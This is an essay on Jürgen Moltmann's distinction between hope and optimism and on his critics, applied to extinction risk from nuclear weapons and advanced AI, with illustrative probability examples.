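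Moltmann illustrates the vices of presumption and despair with two figures from Greek myth. Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, stands for the presumption of nineteenth-century thinkers, Marx among them, who expected people to build the realm of freedom that God had failed to deliver. Sisyphus, who must push the same boulder uphill forever, stands for the despair of twentieth-century existentialists such as Albert Camus, who recommended thinking clearly and giving up hope.

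Moltmann finds despair even in people who smile, expect nothing and call themselves realists. He describes their outlook with a phrase from the novelist Robert Musil, "the utopia of the status quo." On this account, some complacency is a form of despair. A man who ignores a danger because he assumes that everything will go on as before may look carefree, but he has also stopped believing that anything could be different. Moltmann judges presumption less harshly, writing that presumptuous movements for a better world contain more true hope than skeptical realism does.

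Moltmann argues that the realists overlook possibilities. The world is still changing and nothing has yet come to an end, so he claims that only hope deserves to be called realistic. This sounds much more like Bloch than like an argument from promise, and it proves less than Moltmann needs, because an open future could include catastrophe. Confidence has to come from the promise, but in 1964 Moltmann did not keep the two arguments separate.

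### Futurum and adventus

Moltmann later distinguished them with two Latin words. *Futurum* means what will be, the future that grows out of the past and present as an oak grows from an acorn. *Adventus* means what is coming, the future that arrives from God.

In *The Coming of God* (1995), Moltmann argues that *futurum*, the future that grows out of the present, offers no special reason for hope, because it will itself pass away and because tendencies already at work cannot produce anything astonishingly new. He makes this argument against Bloch, who wanted a truly new future but looked for it in the tendencies of history. Moltmann says that such a future fails because of death. *Adventus* translates *parousia*, the New Testament word for Christ's coming in glory. Its model is again the resurrection, because the living Christ did not develop out of the dead one.

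Moltmann's historical example is the destruction of Jerusalem in 587 BC. The prophets who lived through that period promised a new exodus, a new covenant and a new temple, although nothing in their circumstances suggested that these would come. They described the future in images taken from what they had lost. Moltmann also concludes from this that God gathers up the old creation and makes it new, rather than throwing it away and starting again.

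Moltmann had not yet worked out the distinction between *futurum* and *adventus* when he wrote *Theology of Hope*. He uses *adventus* there, but contrasts it with *praesentia*, Christ's presence, rather than with *futurum*. Rojas Contreras finds only an early form of the distinction in the 1964 book and dates its formal development to two years later, in the essay "Trends in Eschatology." Moltmann returned to it in *God in Creation* (1985) and *The Coming of God* (1995). Volf recommends *Theology of Hope* but quotes a definition of *futurum* from *The Coming of God*.

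The two Latin words are a convenient way to state Moltmann's claim but are not evidence for it, since having a word for a future that comes from God does not show that there is one. The two futures they describe are also connected. Rojas Contreras stresses that *adventus* gives direction to the futures that people can plan and opens possibilities that the present seemed to rule out. For example, people negotiate a peace treaty and can more or less predict it, but a Christian may also see it as an early sign of what God has promised.

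### A forecast and a promise

Volf uses this distinction to explain why optimism differs from hope. Optimism comes from extrapolation. We look at what has happened, assume that causes will keep having their usual effects, and infer what is likely to happen next. In Volf's examples, one of his sons could read a storybook in kindergarten, which gave Volf good grounds for optimism about first grade. Another son threw a ball very well at the age of two, but that didn't justify counting on a professional contract to pay for Volf's retirement.

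Volf does not dismiss well-grounded optimism, which families, economies and governments all need. But hope rests on God's faithfulness to a promise, so it can survive when every extrapolation is bleak. Volf discusses only positive expectations, but extrapolation can lead people to dread just as easily, as the AI forecasts of late 2026 show.

A forecaster working that November might extend the recent speedup in AI progress to a date when AI could replace human researchers, consider how likely alignment is to fail, and arrive at a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. She could be wrong at any step, and she should revise her estimate when new evidence appears. For example, it should fall if progress slows the next quarter or someone finds a reliable way to control these systems.

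Her brother, a Christian, relies on a promise. He believes that God raised Jesus and has promised to raise the dead and renew creation. Because he trusts God, he concludes that this will happen. The pace of AI development doesn't change how much reason he has to believe it. His confidence should fall if he finds reason to think that Jesus stayed dead or that God does not keep promises.

Suppose that his sister now asks him how likely humanity is to die out by 2036. He cannot learn from the promise whether the curve will flatten, governments will step in or alignment will work. To estimate the odds, he has to study the same evidence she does. If he cuts her 10% to 2% because God is faithful, he is treating the promise as evidence about the next ten years, and has become an optimist for religious reasons. Moltmann rejects this reasoning in *Theology of Hope*. He sees no point in using the record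 of past fulfillments for "making calculations for the future," because God is free to keep a promise in surprising ways.

The brother's hope does not depend on the trend, partly because of what he believes God has promised. If God had promised that people would still be living on earth in 2100, the brother could cite that promise to his sister, and her evidence would bear on whether he had understood God correctly. Hope that rests on a promise is independent of circumstances only when the promise does not concern the events being forecast, though Volf writes as if this were true of all such hope.

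Stephen Williams (1996), in *The Problem with Moltmann*, finds the same limit in Moltmann's own position. In Moltmann's view, God has promised possibilities rather than a good outcome in the near term, and these possibilities leave no excuse for despair and every reason to act. Williams then asks how Moltmann can call this hope "this-worldly" if it is compatible with the world's devastation. The question is fair, because Moltmann insisted that the resurrection concerns "the future of the very earth on which his cross stands." Moltmann wrote more about human survival in later works.

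Williams prefers to explain Christian action in the world by love. A man can look after his dog because he loves it, whatever he believes about the resurrection of dogs. Likewise, a mother can campaign against a dangerous technology because she loves her children and does not want them to die, without any view about the end of history. This is simpler than Moltmann's account and probably closer to what moves most people. Moltmann had already answered it in 1964, when he wrote, "As if there could be love without hope for the beloved!" The mother does have hope for her children, but it is an everyday hope that they will live, and it depends on their chances of survival.

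### The optimism of the 1960s

*Theology of Hope* appeared in English in 1967 and made the front page of the *New York Times*. It succeeded partly because of its timing. John F. Kennedy's presidency was recent, the civil rights movement was under way, and reformers would soon take charge in Czechoslovakia. Volf, who admires the book, thinks that most of what people felt in those years was optimism, with the civil rights movement as an important exception, and that this optimism led them to misread the book.

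Other critics blame Moltmann as well as his readers. Roger Olson, an American theologian, writes in a sidebar to Christianity Today's interview that the early work was in many respects "tied to the optimistic, future-oriented spirit of the 1960s." Olson thinks Moltmann tried to correct the imbalance in his next major book, *The Crucified God* (1972), by describing a God who suffers. Hendrikus Berkhof, a Dutch theologian, identified the central issue when he described Moltmann's method as extrapolation.

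Moltmann replied that he was anticipating, not extrapolating from the past on the assumption that things will go on as they have. By anticipation he meant living now in the light of something that has begun to arrive but is not complete. He could also point to the 1964 text, where he insists that death is real death and that guilt and suffering remain, even for believers. In the interview he says that our optimism may break down, but our hope will be reborn if we stay close to Christ.

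The reply works for the central argument of *Theology of Hope*, which would be just as strong if the 1960s had been a decade of defeats. It is less convincing for some of what Moltmann wrote soon afterward. In *Religion, Revolution, and the Future* (1969), he expressed an optimism about technology that does not come from God's promise, writing that the possibilities of "consciously controlling the evolution of nature and the progress of history" were multiplying immeasurably.

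The confusion also continued after the 1960s. *The Costs of a Moltmannian Theological Hope* (2014), a chapter from the book *Our Only Hope*, describes a popular version of Moltmann's ideas among clergy and churchgoers, some of whom have never read him. This version merges Christian hope with the modern belief that things are getting better every day, and leaves out Moltmann's doubts about secular hope. The chapter's evidence comes from sermons and writings rather than a survey, so it is hard to say how common this version is. But the chapter suggests that people can adopt Moltmann's language of hope and remain optimists.

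### Whether faith becomes politics

Moltmann and his Catholic friend Johann Baptist Metz started a new political theology in Germany, and Moltmann influenced liberation theologians in the Americas such as James Cone and Gustavo Gutiérrez. Many conservative Christians were alarmed. The 1974 article in Christianity Today accused him of equating Christian hope for God's kingdom with Marxist hope for a human one, and of trusting people far too much to bring it about. Joseph Ratzinger later made his own criticism of political theology.

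The article's strongest evidence concerned violence. Moltmann had called the choice between violence and nonviolence "an illusionary problem." In his view, the real question was whether force was justified and proportionate to its ends. He also warned that revolutionaries should use violence only with great restraint, and asked how anyone could reach a nonviolent society by violent means. The article quoted these warnings but treated them as inadequate.

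Moltmann had a good answer to the larger charge. Christianity Today's *The Theology of Hope*, a report on the first debate about the book in 1968, explains that he did not think people could build God's kingdom by their own work. He believed that God would bring it in God's own time, and that Christians act in the meantime out of obedience to the God who promised it. The last paragraph of *Theology of Hope* similarly says that hope frees people from trying to redeem themselves and so frees them to serve others. Even the 1974 critic admitted that Moltmann at least partly recognized this.

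Gutiérrez and the Brazilian theologian Rubem Alves had nearly the opposite complaint, that Moltmann's attention to the future drew him away from present misery and injustice, and that his language had too few roots in people's actual struggles. Rojas Contreras calls this a careless reading, since Moltmann's hope begins at the cross, among people who suffer. Still, Gutiérrez and Alves noticed how little Moltmann says in the book about what anyone should do, a gap the conservatives overlooked.

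Some of Moltmann's critics in the 1968 debate asked for more specific guidance, and he readily agreed that much work remained. A believer who accepts his argument has a reason to oppose whatever threatens human life, but no way to choose between methods such as campaigning to halt AI development and working for a company that is trying to make AI safe.

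## Moltmann on whether humanity will survive

By the 1980s Moltmann was writing about human extinction as something that could happen soon. Williams reports that in *God in Creation* (1985) Moltmann refused to treat God's promise as a guarantee against it, because doing so would mean not taking nuclear weapons seriously. Late in life, in *The Spirit of Hope* (2019), he gave his shortest answer to whether humanity will survive, which is that nobody knows. He calls this "actually a good thing" because people who were certain of the outcome would do nothing. He is partly right about when action is worthwhile, but he also asks readers to trust that we will survive, which looks a lot like the optimism he had spent decades rejecting.

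### The end-time since Hiroshima

Moltmann writes in *The Coming of God* that until 1945 the human race recovered from epidemics and wars without anyone having to plan for it, but that since Hiroshima its survival has depended on deliberate policy. He calls the present the "end-time" in a purely secular sense, meaning an age in which humanity could end at any moment. He also thinks no later age will be free of the danger, because people will not forget how to split the atom.

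The struggle for survival is therefore a struggle for time, which Moltmann describes as "a fight without victory." As an invented example, if the chance of a war that kills everyone were 1% every year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and would last 100 years on average. Halving the yearly risk would raise the chance of lasting a century to about 61% and double the average to 200 years. But any constant yearly risk, however small, makes extinction nearly certain eventually, so humanity could survive indefinitely only if the risk kept falling.

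Moltmann added that people cannot learn to handle such dangers by trial and error, because after a full nuclear war nobody would be left to learn from it. He saw a similar problem in genetic engineering, since nobody can recapture bacteria once they are loose. He also counted two slower processes as end-times: the destruction of the environment and the impoverishment of what he called the Third World. In 1995 he was already warning that "intelligent machines" in rich countries were making workers in poor ones superfluous.

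In *God and the Nuclear Catastrophe*, Moltmann (1988) denies that nuclear annihilation would have any apocalyptic meaning. The philosopher Günther Anders had accused his contemporaries in 1954 of being blind to the apocalypse. Moltmann shared Anders's view of the danger, but thought that calling it by the biblical word "apocalypse" disguised a human crime as an act of God and encouraged people to put up with it. In *The Coming of God*, he wrote that "nothing has a more fatal effect than the expectation of a fatal future."

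In the same book, Moltmann rejects the idea that people could bring about God's new world by wrecking this one. If catastrophe caused Christ's return, people could force God to act by causing one. He argues instead that Christ's coming ends the world's misery and that no disaster can summon him.

Moltmann thinks that if the worst happens, the remaining ground for hope is God's faithfulness to what God has made. He writes that this hope "is not optimism". Nobody can assure us that the worst will not happen, he says, and all the laws of experience even suggest that it will. *Creating a Just Future* (1990), a review in the *Melanesian Journal of Theology*, describes the same position in his 1989 book of that name. According to the review, he holds that God would suffer a real loss if people destroyed the earth, but could still bring the annihilated world into a new creation. Like Pieper's, this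 hope does not depend on humanity surviving, so it cannot by itself explain why anyone should work to prevent extinction.

### The argument from an open future

The passage in *The Spirit of Hope* supplies a reason. It is only a few sentences long, and it contains six claims:

1. We do not know whether humanity will survive.
2. If we knew that it would not survive, we would do nothing.
3. If we knew that it would survive, we would also do nothing.
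4. Only a future open to both outcomes forces us to do what survival requires.
5. We must therefore act as if the future of life depends on us.
6. We must trust at the same time that we and our children will survive and thrive.

Claim 1 is true, and the AI forecasts of 2026 do not contradict it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk within a decade leaves both survival and extinction possible. But so would an estimate of 1% or 99%, so people cannot judge how worried to be just from knowing that the future is open. The claim also needs a time limit, since humanity could survive this century and die out in the next.

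Claim 2 is right about prevention. If extinction were certain whatever anyone did, nobody would have a reason to try to stop it, but people would still have reasons to do other things. Later in the chapter Moltmann praises the hospice movement, whose workers care for people they know are dying. People certain of doom could likewise comfort their children, make up with their brothers and feed the hungry while food lasted.

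Moltmann had made this point himself in 1995, in *The Coming of God*. According to legend, Luther said he would plant an apple tree today even if he knew the world would end tomorrow. Moltmann reads the saying as an unconditional yes to life in the face of death. He also describes a hope for situations where disaster can no longer be averted, and says it protects people from rage, depression and self-destruction. If he was right in 1995, the claim that "we would do nothing" is too strong.

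Michael Rosenberger describes a more direct challenge from the French thinker Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who argues that people must believe that an environmental catastrophe is certain to come, because only then will they find the resolve to prevent it. This is an odd demand, since anyone who acts to prevent a catastrophe must think at some level that it might not happen. Dupuy could still be right that a vivid conviction of doom moves people more than a probability does. Neither man's argument settles whether fear leads people to act, which is a question for psychologists.

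Claim 3 is weaker. In his own chapter, Moltmann complains of a widening gap between rich and poor, and of insecure work that ruins people's plans for their lives. Guaranteed survival of the species would fix neither. In the 1990s he estimated that hunger and disease were killing fifty million people a year, even though humanity as a species was surviving. People who were certain that humanity would survive would still have good reason to improve how people live.

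Both claims about certainty also leave out why a person might be certain. A patient with an infection may know that she will recover because she knows that she will take her antibiotics. That gives her no reason to stop taking them, and if she did stop, she would no longer know that she will recover. A town council may be sure that the town will flood because it is sure that nobody will build a sea wall, but it still ought to build one. People have no reason to act when they cannot influence the outcome, but they can be certain of an outcome that they do influence.

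Conversely, if an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the earth and nobody can deflect it, the future is as open as it could be, but nobody has a reason to try to prevent the impact. So claim 4 picks out the wrong condition.

### What one percentage point is worth

A second example, also with invented figures, illustrates the right condition. One measure cuts the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9%. Another, in a much more dangerous world, cuts it from 90% to 89%. Each adds one percentage point to the chance of survival. If eight billion people are alive, each saves 80 million lives on average over many such cases. If the measures cost the same and survival would be equally good in both worlds, the reasons for taking them are equally strong.

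Raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% is expected to save as many lives as raising it from 10% to 11%, but the two measures may not feel equal. The first removes a tenth of the risk and the second only a ninetieth, which makes the second look futile. But the second increases the chance of survival by a tenth of its previous value and the first by only a ninetieth, so described this way the second looks more impressive.

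The strength of the reason for a measure depends on how much it reduces the risk, multiplied by what is at stake. If Moltmann's two kinds of certainty mean that nothing anyone does will matter, then no measure reduces the risk in either case. Anywhere between them, a person who gives up because the forecast has risen from 10% to 90% has made a mistake, unless the available measures also no longer reduce the risk.

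The forecast still matters in other ways. Nobody can reduce a 0.5% risk by a full percentage point. A very high estimate may be evidence that the obvious measures have already failed. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of dying within ten years might sensibly save less for retirement and spend more time with her family.

Moltmann wanted Christians to act for peace and justice "contrary to all historical chances of success." The calculation supports him against anyone who uses long odds as an excuse not to act. It doesn't support ignoring those chances when choosing between two ways of reducing the same danger, because the more effective way saves more people. This provides some of the practical guidance that *Theology of Hope* lacked, though the calculation used an invented effect, and estimating the effect of a real campaign or research project is much harder.

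Claim 5, that we must act as if the future of life depends on us, is close to literally true of humanity as a whole. The reviewer of *Creating a Just Future* notes that Moltmann speaks of God intervening in the crisis only by calling and enabling people to act. But the claim is an exaggeration when applied to any one person. An engineer or a voter will usually change the odds of survival by far less than a percentage point, and someone who feels personally responsible for eight billion lives may find it hard to do anything.

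### Numbing

An open future does not force people to act, because the future has been open since 1945 and Moltmann spends much of the chapter complaining that people don't act. He explains their inaction as "nuclear numbing," a term he takes from American psychologists. People repress their anxiety about the bomb, try to forget it and live as if it were not there. He thinks the danger still troubles them unconsciously and weakens their love of life.

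Moltmann calls the response to environmental damage "ecological numbing", but he describes people who know about the damage and still do nothing, whereas in the nuclear case people push the knowledge away. People can hardly forget the changing climate, he says, because they can see it, feel it and sometimes smell it. In a passage from *Ethics of Hope* that the blog PostBarthian quotes, he lists melting ice, spreading deserts and dying species, and says that we know all this, or could know it, "but it is as if we were paralysed." In both cases, doing nothing makes the catastrophe more likely.

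Numbing differs from complacency, which better information might correct. A numb person already suspects the truth, and more alarming information may only give them more to repress. Moltmann noticed in the 1990s that many people in rich countries expected a terrible catastrophe within their own generation, yet this did not affect their holiday plans.

Moltmann's remedy is to make fear more specific. In *The Coming of God* he calls fear the reverse side of hope, because it alerts people to dangers they could not otherwise avoid. He says people need both this foresight and courage, since they become stupid without the first and cowardly without the second. According to a publisher's summary of one of his late books, on the climate crisis, he wanted people to narrow a general fear down to concrete ones so that they could still act. Someone who fears that a particular company is testing its AI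 models carelessly can work out whom to write to, for example, while a fear that AI will somehow end everything gives a person nothing to do.

This account of numbing is plausible, but Moltmann offers little evidence for it beyond his own observation. His one example is that many people remembered the nuclear threat only in 2009, when Barack Obama gave a speech in Prague calling for a world without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a proposal to end the danger reminded them of it. But they may have forgotten it simply because the Cold War was over and the risk had fallen.

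### The attraction of destroying a rotten world

The argument from an open future assumes that people want humanity to survive. Moltmann did not assume this. He belonged to a generation that Germany had raised for a murderous war, and he remembered how death became so familiar that survivors grew indifferent to living. He quotes Albert Camus, who wrote after the war that the mystery of Europe was that "life is no longer loved." Moltmann thought that people who do not love life are ready to kill and likely to be killed.

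Moltmann heard the same attitude in a fascist general's cry of "Long live death!" during the Spanish Civil War, and in the terrorists who announced after the 2004 Madrid bombings that they loved death as their enemies loved life. He suspects that such killers feel like gods with power over life and death. He most fears that people will go further and decide that the whole world is rotten or godless, so that they become willing to die if they can destroy it and death becomes "a fascinating divinity."

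This matters for survival because nuclear deterrence works only on people who want to live, and treaties rest on the same assumption. Moltmann asks what would happen if a cornered nation with nuclear weapons and no hope behaved like a suicide bomber toward the rest of humanity. Such a government would see an open future as an opportunity. Moltmann groups terrorists, the SS and students who shoot their classmates under a "religion of death". A few slogans are weak evidence for so broad a diagnosis, but his point about deterrence requires only one such government.

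He also takes seriously the doubt that humanity needs to exist at all. The dinosaurs came and went, and he finds no answer in the stars or our genes to whether there should be human beings. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for a duty to exist. Moltmann thinks rational arguments are not enough, and that people need an assurance that comes before reasoning. As a Christian, he finds it in God's eternal yes to human life. He warns that without some answer, any culture that affirms life lacks a secure foundation. That seems overstated, since most parents want their children to live without first deciding whether humanity should exist. His answer is more useful in replying to someone who has come to hate the world, because it gives a believer grounds to say the world is worth keeping even when much of it is rotten.

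### Whether trust in survival is optimism

Claim 6 is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of Moltmann's thought, and he did not always put it this way. He earlier wrote of trusting in God's faithfulness, and later of trusting that we will survive. In the 1989 version, quoted in a review of *Creating a Just Future*, people must act as though everything depended on them and trust that God "will remain true to His creation, and not let it fall." In *On a Culture of Life in the Dangers of This Time*, a lecture he seems to have given in about 2010, Moltmann (2013) asks them to trust "that we and our children will win life and survive." By 2019 he asks them to trust that "our children and we will survive and thrive."

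If the 2019 wording expresses an expectation, it is optimism. It also creates a problem for Moltmann's argument, because if certainty of survival would make people idle, strong confidence in it should make them at least somewhat lazier. Moltmann also had no promise on which to base this expectation, because he had denied since 1985 that God guarantees the world against annihilation.

In this sentence, Moltmann probably uses "survive" to mean the human race continuing on earth, as he has just done several times. The sentence might be easier to defend if the word meant eternal life.

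A better defense is that trust here is a way of acting. A climber who has to cross a doubtful ledge may put her full weight on it because hesitating would make a fall more likely. She need not believe that the ledge will probably hold. Similarly, parents might raise and educate their children for a long life while accepting a grave forecast. This is close to Pettit's view of hope as acting as if the prospect were good, and it is not optimism as long as the trust doesn't change how likely they think survival is. They should still support precautions, just as the climber should still use a rope.

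The end of the chapter seems to return to the 1989 version. There Moltmann places the trust in a God who is near and saves, however much the dangers grow. A person could trust God in that sense and still expect humanity to die out. As with the forecaster's Christian brother, the test is whether trust has lowered the person's estimate of the risk. If it hasn't, the person may be relying on God or just refusing to give up.

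Moltmann probably did lower his own estimate a little. Greuter (2025), in *Ich wundere mich jeden Morgen …*, published a written interview that Moltmann completed in early 2024, a few months before he died at 98. In it he says that the human experiment has neither succeeded nor failed, and that this is no time for technological optimism or for talk of a last generation. But he also believes that younger people will do better than his own generation did. He still holds to the poet Friedrich Hölderlin's line that where there is danger, what saves us also grows, which opens the chapter in *The Spirit of Hope*. He says he believes it because he has experienced it himself.

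That argument is an extrapolation from past events to future ones, the kind that Volf identifies with optimism. It is also weak, because only survivors can make it. The friend who died beside Moltmann in Hamburg was in the same danger, and nothing saved him. Whenever anyone looks back, humanity will have survived every danger so far, however large the risks were. Moltmann was more careful when Greuter asked whether God ever gives up hope in human beings. He believed that God never does, "so long as there are human beings."

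## Critics of the distinction, 2000 to 2017

Christian writers from Pieper to Volf insist that hope is not optimism. Critics answer that Christian hope is just optimism about how history ends. They also argue that a hope compatible with every forecast cannot guide anyone, and that hope comforts secure people while keeping oppressed people quiet.

The writers most relevant to these objections do not all accept them. Terry Eagleton, a British literary critic and more or less a Marxist, mostly defends Christianity against the first of them. The American theologian Kathryn Tanner goes further than most in separating hope from the world's future, and thinks Christians lose nothing by doing so. Only Miguel De La Torre, a social ethicist at the Iliff School of Theology in Denver, argues that Christians should give up hope.

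### Optimism about the end of the story

Christians who recite the Nicene Creed say they look for the resurrection of the dead and the life of the world to come. If they are sure these will come, they expect things to turn out well, and it is not obvious why "optimism" should stop applying at the end of history. The critic George Steiner made a related complaint in 1961. Ward explains in *Steiner and Eagleton* that Steiner thought Christianity was hostile to tragedy because it makes God's ways just and rational.

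Eagleton's *Hope without Optimism* (2015) grew out of lectures at the University of Virginia. Eagleton attacks two kinds of optimist. The first is cheerful by temperament. In a remark quoted by Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, Eagleton says that expecting a good outcome because you are an optimist is as irrational as expecting it "because you are an Albanian." The second believes that history is bound to improve. *Hope without Optimism by Terry Eagleton*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, points out that these charges conflict, since optimism can hardly be both a mood that ignores reasons and a theory of history. The reviewer suggests a better charge, that optimists don't take enough account of the evidence. If that is the charge, an optimist with good evidence has done nothing wrong, and the question about Christians becomes whether they have good grounds for believing in the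 resurrection.

Eagleton treats Christian hope sympathetically. *Onwards and upwards* (Reynolds, 2016) quotes his claim that Christians and Marxists are "gloomier about the current condition of humanity than liberals and social reformers" but far more hopeful about its prospects. Neither group expects steady progress toward that better future. For Christians, salvation comes unpredictably and through the cross, and *Hope without Optimism, by Terry Eagleton* (Gopal, 2015) quotes Eagleton's view that the resurrection is hopeful precisely because of the agony it redeems. According to *Reasons for the hope within him* (Vernon, 2015), Eagleton calls this kind of hope "joyful expectation" and denies that it is wishful thinking.

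But Eagleton never says whether any of this is true. Vernon notes that readers have to guess whether Eagleton's own hope lies in God's grace or in the chance that history may still go well. Eagleton's claim for politics is much more modest than the Christian one. He says people will never rid the world of conflict but could improve it a great deal, so that "all might be well enough." He also says that the ruin of history would justify despair only if it had been fixed in advance, because otherwise events could have gone differently.

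A critic can turn two of Eagleton's points against Christianity, though he does not. If only a predestined catastrophe justifies despair, then a predestined salvation should justify equal confidence. Eagleton also complains that Ernst Bloch made hope unnecessary by building progress into nature, since the good future would arrive whether or not anyone hoped for it. But God's promise is supposed to be more reliable than any tendency in matter, so it should make hope unnecessary too. Because salvation comes through the cross, the route to it is terrible and no trend leads there, but salvation is still just as certain.

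Nicholas Lash, a Catholic theologian at Cambridge, had offered probably the best reply a generation earlier. In *All Shall Be Well*, Lash (1982) argues that optimism and despair both "know the answer." Each assumes an ending that human history does not yet have. Lash thinks hope is more like a request than a prediction.

The difficult case for this view is Julian of Norwich, the medieval mystic who wrote that all shall be well, and all manner of thing shall be well, which looks like a prediction. Lash replies that a sentence's grammar does not settle how a person is using it. A comfortable person can use Julian's words to avoid thinking about someone else's pain, whereas Julian wrote them while considering all the suffering in creation. Lash concludes that the sentence expresses Christian hope only if the speaker is praying for what it describes.

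This describes the attitude well, but it doesn't remove the belief. A girl whose father has promised to come to her school play may ask him again at breakfast whether he is coming. She is making a request and knows it is up to him, but she also expects him to be there. Lash more or less concedes this when he admits that Julian's words seem to rule out ultimate failure. He wants Christians to hold that conviction while knowing that all their own projects eventually fail.

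A more recent defense draws on Aquinas, who held that hope takes its certainty from faith. Di Ceglie (2025), in *Thomas Aquinas and the Certainty of Hope*, approves of Nicholas Lombardo's reading that hope's certain expectation is "an affective tending toward God, not a judgement about the future." If so, hoping is not predicting. But Di Ceglie also says that faith is an act of the intellect, so a believer who has both virtues still makes the judgment through faith.

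The objection therefore shows that Christian hope includes a confident belief about how everything ends. A Christian who claims to have no such belief has given up part of the creed. If the belief is false, the hope is mistaken, just as an optimist's expectation can be, however courageous the believer. But the objection does not show that Christians must be optimistic about elections, wars or the chance of human extinction, because the belief is not about those. Whether to call confidence in a promise "optimism" is then mostly a question about words, though Christians who say flatly that hope is not a view about outcomes are claiming too much.

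### A hope that fits every forecast

A belief about the end that has no bearing on the next decade may be useless for getting through that decade. In an essay on hope, the literary scholar Bruce Robbins considers a mother who refuses to think about the odds that her missing daughter will return. Robbins objects that she is also refusing to ask why her daughter may have left and where she might be now, questions that could help find her. He writes that working out the probabilities "would mean doing something to get her back."

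Eagleton makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Gabriel Marcel, whose "absolute hope" ignores experience and cannot be disappointed. Eagleton thinks that even a vague hope needs some content, and jokes that only a Messiah who never turns up can be trusted not to disappoint. It is fair to ask what a hope is for if nothing could count against it. Reynolds reports Eagleton's more charitable explanation, that Marcel wrote in Nazi-occupied France, when people needed a hope that bad news could not weaken.

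In "Eschatology without a Future?" (2000), Tanner deliberately makes hope independent of the world's future, which makes the essay a good test of this objection. She was responding to growing astronomical evidence that the universe will expand forever. According to *The Importance of Eschatology to Christian Theology*, a survey of theologians' responses, this expansion means that everything from galaxies to living organisms will vanish without a trace. The Scottish theologian John Macquarrie had conceded that a discovery of this kind might be held to falsify Christian faith.

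Tanner wrote for a group of scientists and theologians, including Moltmann and Volf, who met over several years and presented their work at Princeton in March 2000. According to The Christian Century, an American Protestant magazine, the editors of the group's book chose as its theme how far God's new creation would continue the old one and how far it would break with it. Tanner asked instead whether Christians could keep their hope if the world simply ended and nothing in it came afterward.

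Tanner thinks they could, and she argues from the doctrine of creation. Many people assume that this doctrine is about how the universe began, but for Aquinas it meant that the world depends on God for its existence at every moment. He believed on the authority of scripture that the world had a beginning, but he thought that a world without one would depend on God in the same way. So a Christian can believe in creation without settling any question about the first moment of time. Tanner proposes to treat the last things the same way. On her account, eternal life is a relationship with God that people can have now, and neither death nor the end of the universe would break it.

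The idea has precedents. The British biblical scholar C. H. Dodd argued in the 1930s that the kingdom of God had already come, and the German American theologian Paul Tillich wrote that there is no time after time, only eternity above it. Tanner adds an answer to people who think such a view leaves Christians with nothing to do.

In her view, Christians receive life with God as a gift, before they have achieved anything. They ought to live in a way that fits the gift, by sharing with others the good things God gives. The world does not fit it, because people starve and others profit from their starving. A Christian can see what is wrong by comparing the world with the life she already has from God, without picturing a better future society. She also does not need to think that her efforts will last. She ought to feed a hungry man because letting him starve contradicts the life they both receive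 from God, even if every trace of them both will disappear.

Such a reason to act holds whether extinction is unlikely or nearly certain. That answers the objection that a hope which fits every forecast cannot motivate anyone, but it does not answer Robbins, who wanted hope to help with the search. Still, some reasons for acting should not vary with the odds. A father whose son is in prison may visit every week out of love, whatever the chances of parole, but whether he should also spend his savings on a lawyer depends on those chances. He would waste money if he ignored them, and he might stop visiting if he let them decide everything.

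Tanner's view explains well why people should look after those who are alive, but much less well why it would matter if no one came after them. Suppose people stopped having children, and the last generation lived comfortably and died in old age. Nobody would have neglected the hungry, and everyone's relationship with God would be as secure as before. Most people would still think something terrible had happened. Tanner could reply that God is generous to the world as a whole, and that Christians should want the world to go on receiving life, but then she would need to care about the world's future after all.

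The other drawback of Tanner's account is that it is hard to tell what the dead will experience, if anything. Moltmann wanted something more definite. *Our Only Hope* (2014) records his insistence in 2007 that Jews and Christians look for redemption *of* this world rather than *from* it. In his view, God will give a child who died at three the rest of the life that child missed. Moltmann therefore promises more than Tanner does, and his error would be greater if he were wrong.

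This objection is correct that such a hope does not tell people what to do. A person who knows only that God is faithful does not know whether to search the woods or call the daughter's friends. But it does not follow that the hope makes no difference, because it can keep people working when the odds are poor. Tanner's argument shows only that it would be consistent for believers to keep working, not that hope has this effect on most of them.

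### Hope as a comfort of the secure

De La Torre thinks that hope has large effects, most of them bad. *Embracing Hopelessness* (2017) draws many of its arguments from places where people have killed in the name of a better future. A review in *Reading Religion* describes the book's discussion of Sand Creek, where American soldiers massacred Plains Indians in 1864. Americans justified such attacks by Manifest Destiny, the belief that God meant them to occupy the continent. De La Torre calls this "Christian subjugation enfleshed as hope." The settlers believed that God had promised to fulfill their hope. De La Torre adds that any attempt to explain how such horrors will work for good mocks what the victims suffered.

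On this account, hope affects the secure and the oppressed differently. The Christian Century quotes De La Torre's central passage, in which he calls hope "a middle-class privilege" that "soothes the conscience of those complicit with oppressive structures." Such people look forward to God righting every wrong, and so feel no need to right any themselves. For the oppressed, De La Torre writes in Baptist News Global, hope of a reward in heaven is "the ultimate opiate." It numbs their pain and so keeps them under their oppressors' control.

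In a short blog post, De La Torre (2017) rejects Moltmann's hope, which he summarizes as based in "a God who keeps promises" and who is making all things new. He thinks Moltmann's position as a privileged European led him to accept the present too easily, because Moltmann imagined it filled with God. De La Torre asks what that offers people whose lives end early, in genocide or deprivation.

This criticism is only partly fair to Moltmann. He wrote that hope lets people accept the whole of the present, including its grief, but also that it makes them impatient with injustice. De La Torre's question about lives cut short is also one that Moltmann had put to Bloch. The criticism applies better to Tanner, who does locate eternal life in the present.

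Moltmann's own history also complicates his position. He had lost all hope as a prisoner of war, so he was not writing about suffering from a distance. But he had been a soldier of the country that built Auschwitz, and he lived to find hope again, which the people murdered there could not do. De La Torre can fairly say that Moltmann learned his hope as a survivor and may not be able to offer it on behalf of the dead.

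De La Torre recommends solidarity with people in desperate situations in place of hope. In the HTI Open Plaza conversation *Dr. Joshua Bartholomew and Dr. Miguel A. De La Torre*, he argues that hopelessness can lead marginalized people to create change, sometimes by "turning over the bankers' tables at the temple." His reasoning seems to be that people who expect nothing from the existing order have no reason to wait for it or protect it. According to The Christian Century, the gospels show the same attitude. Jesus tells the disciples that God will end history unpredictably and not as a result of their efforts, and asks them to be faithful anyway.

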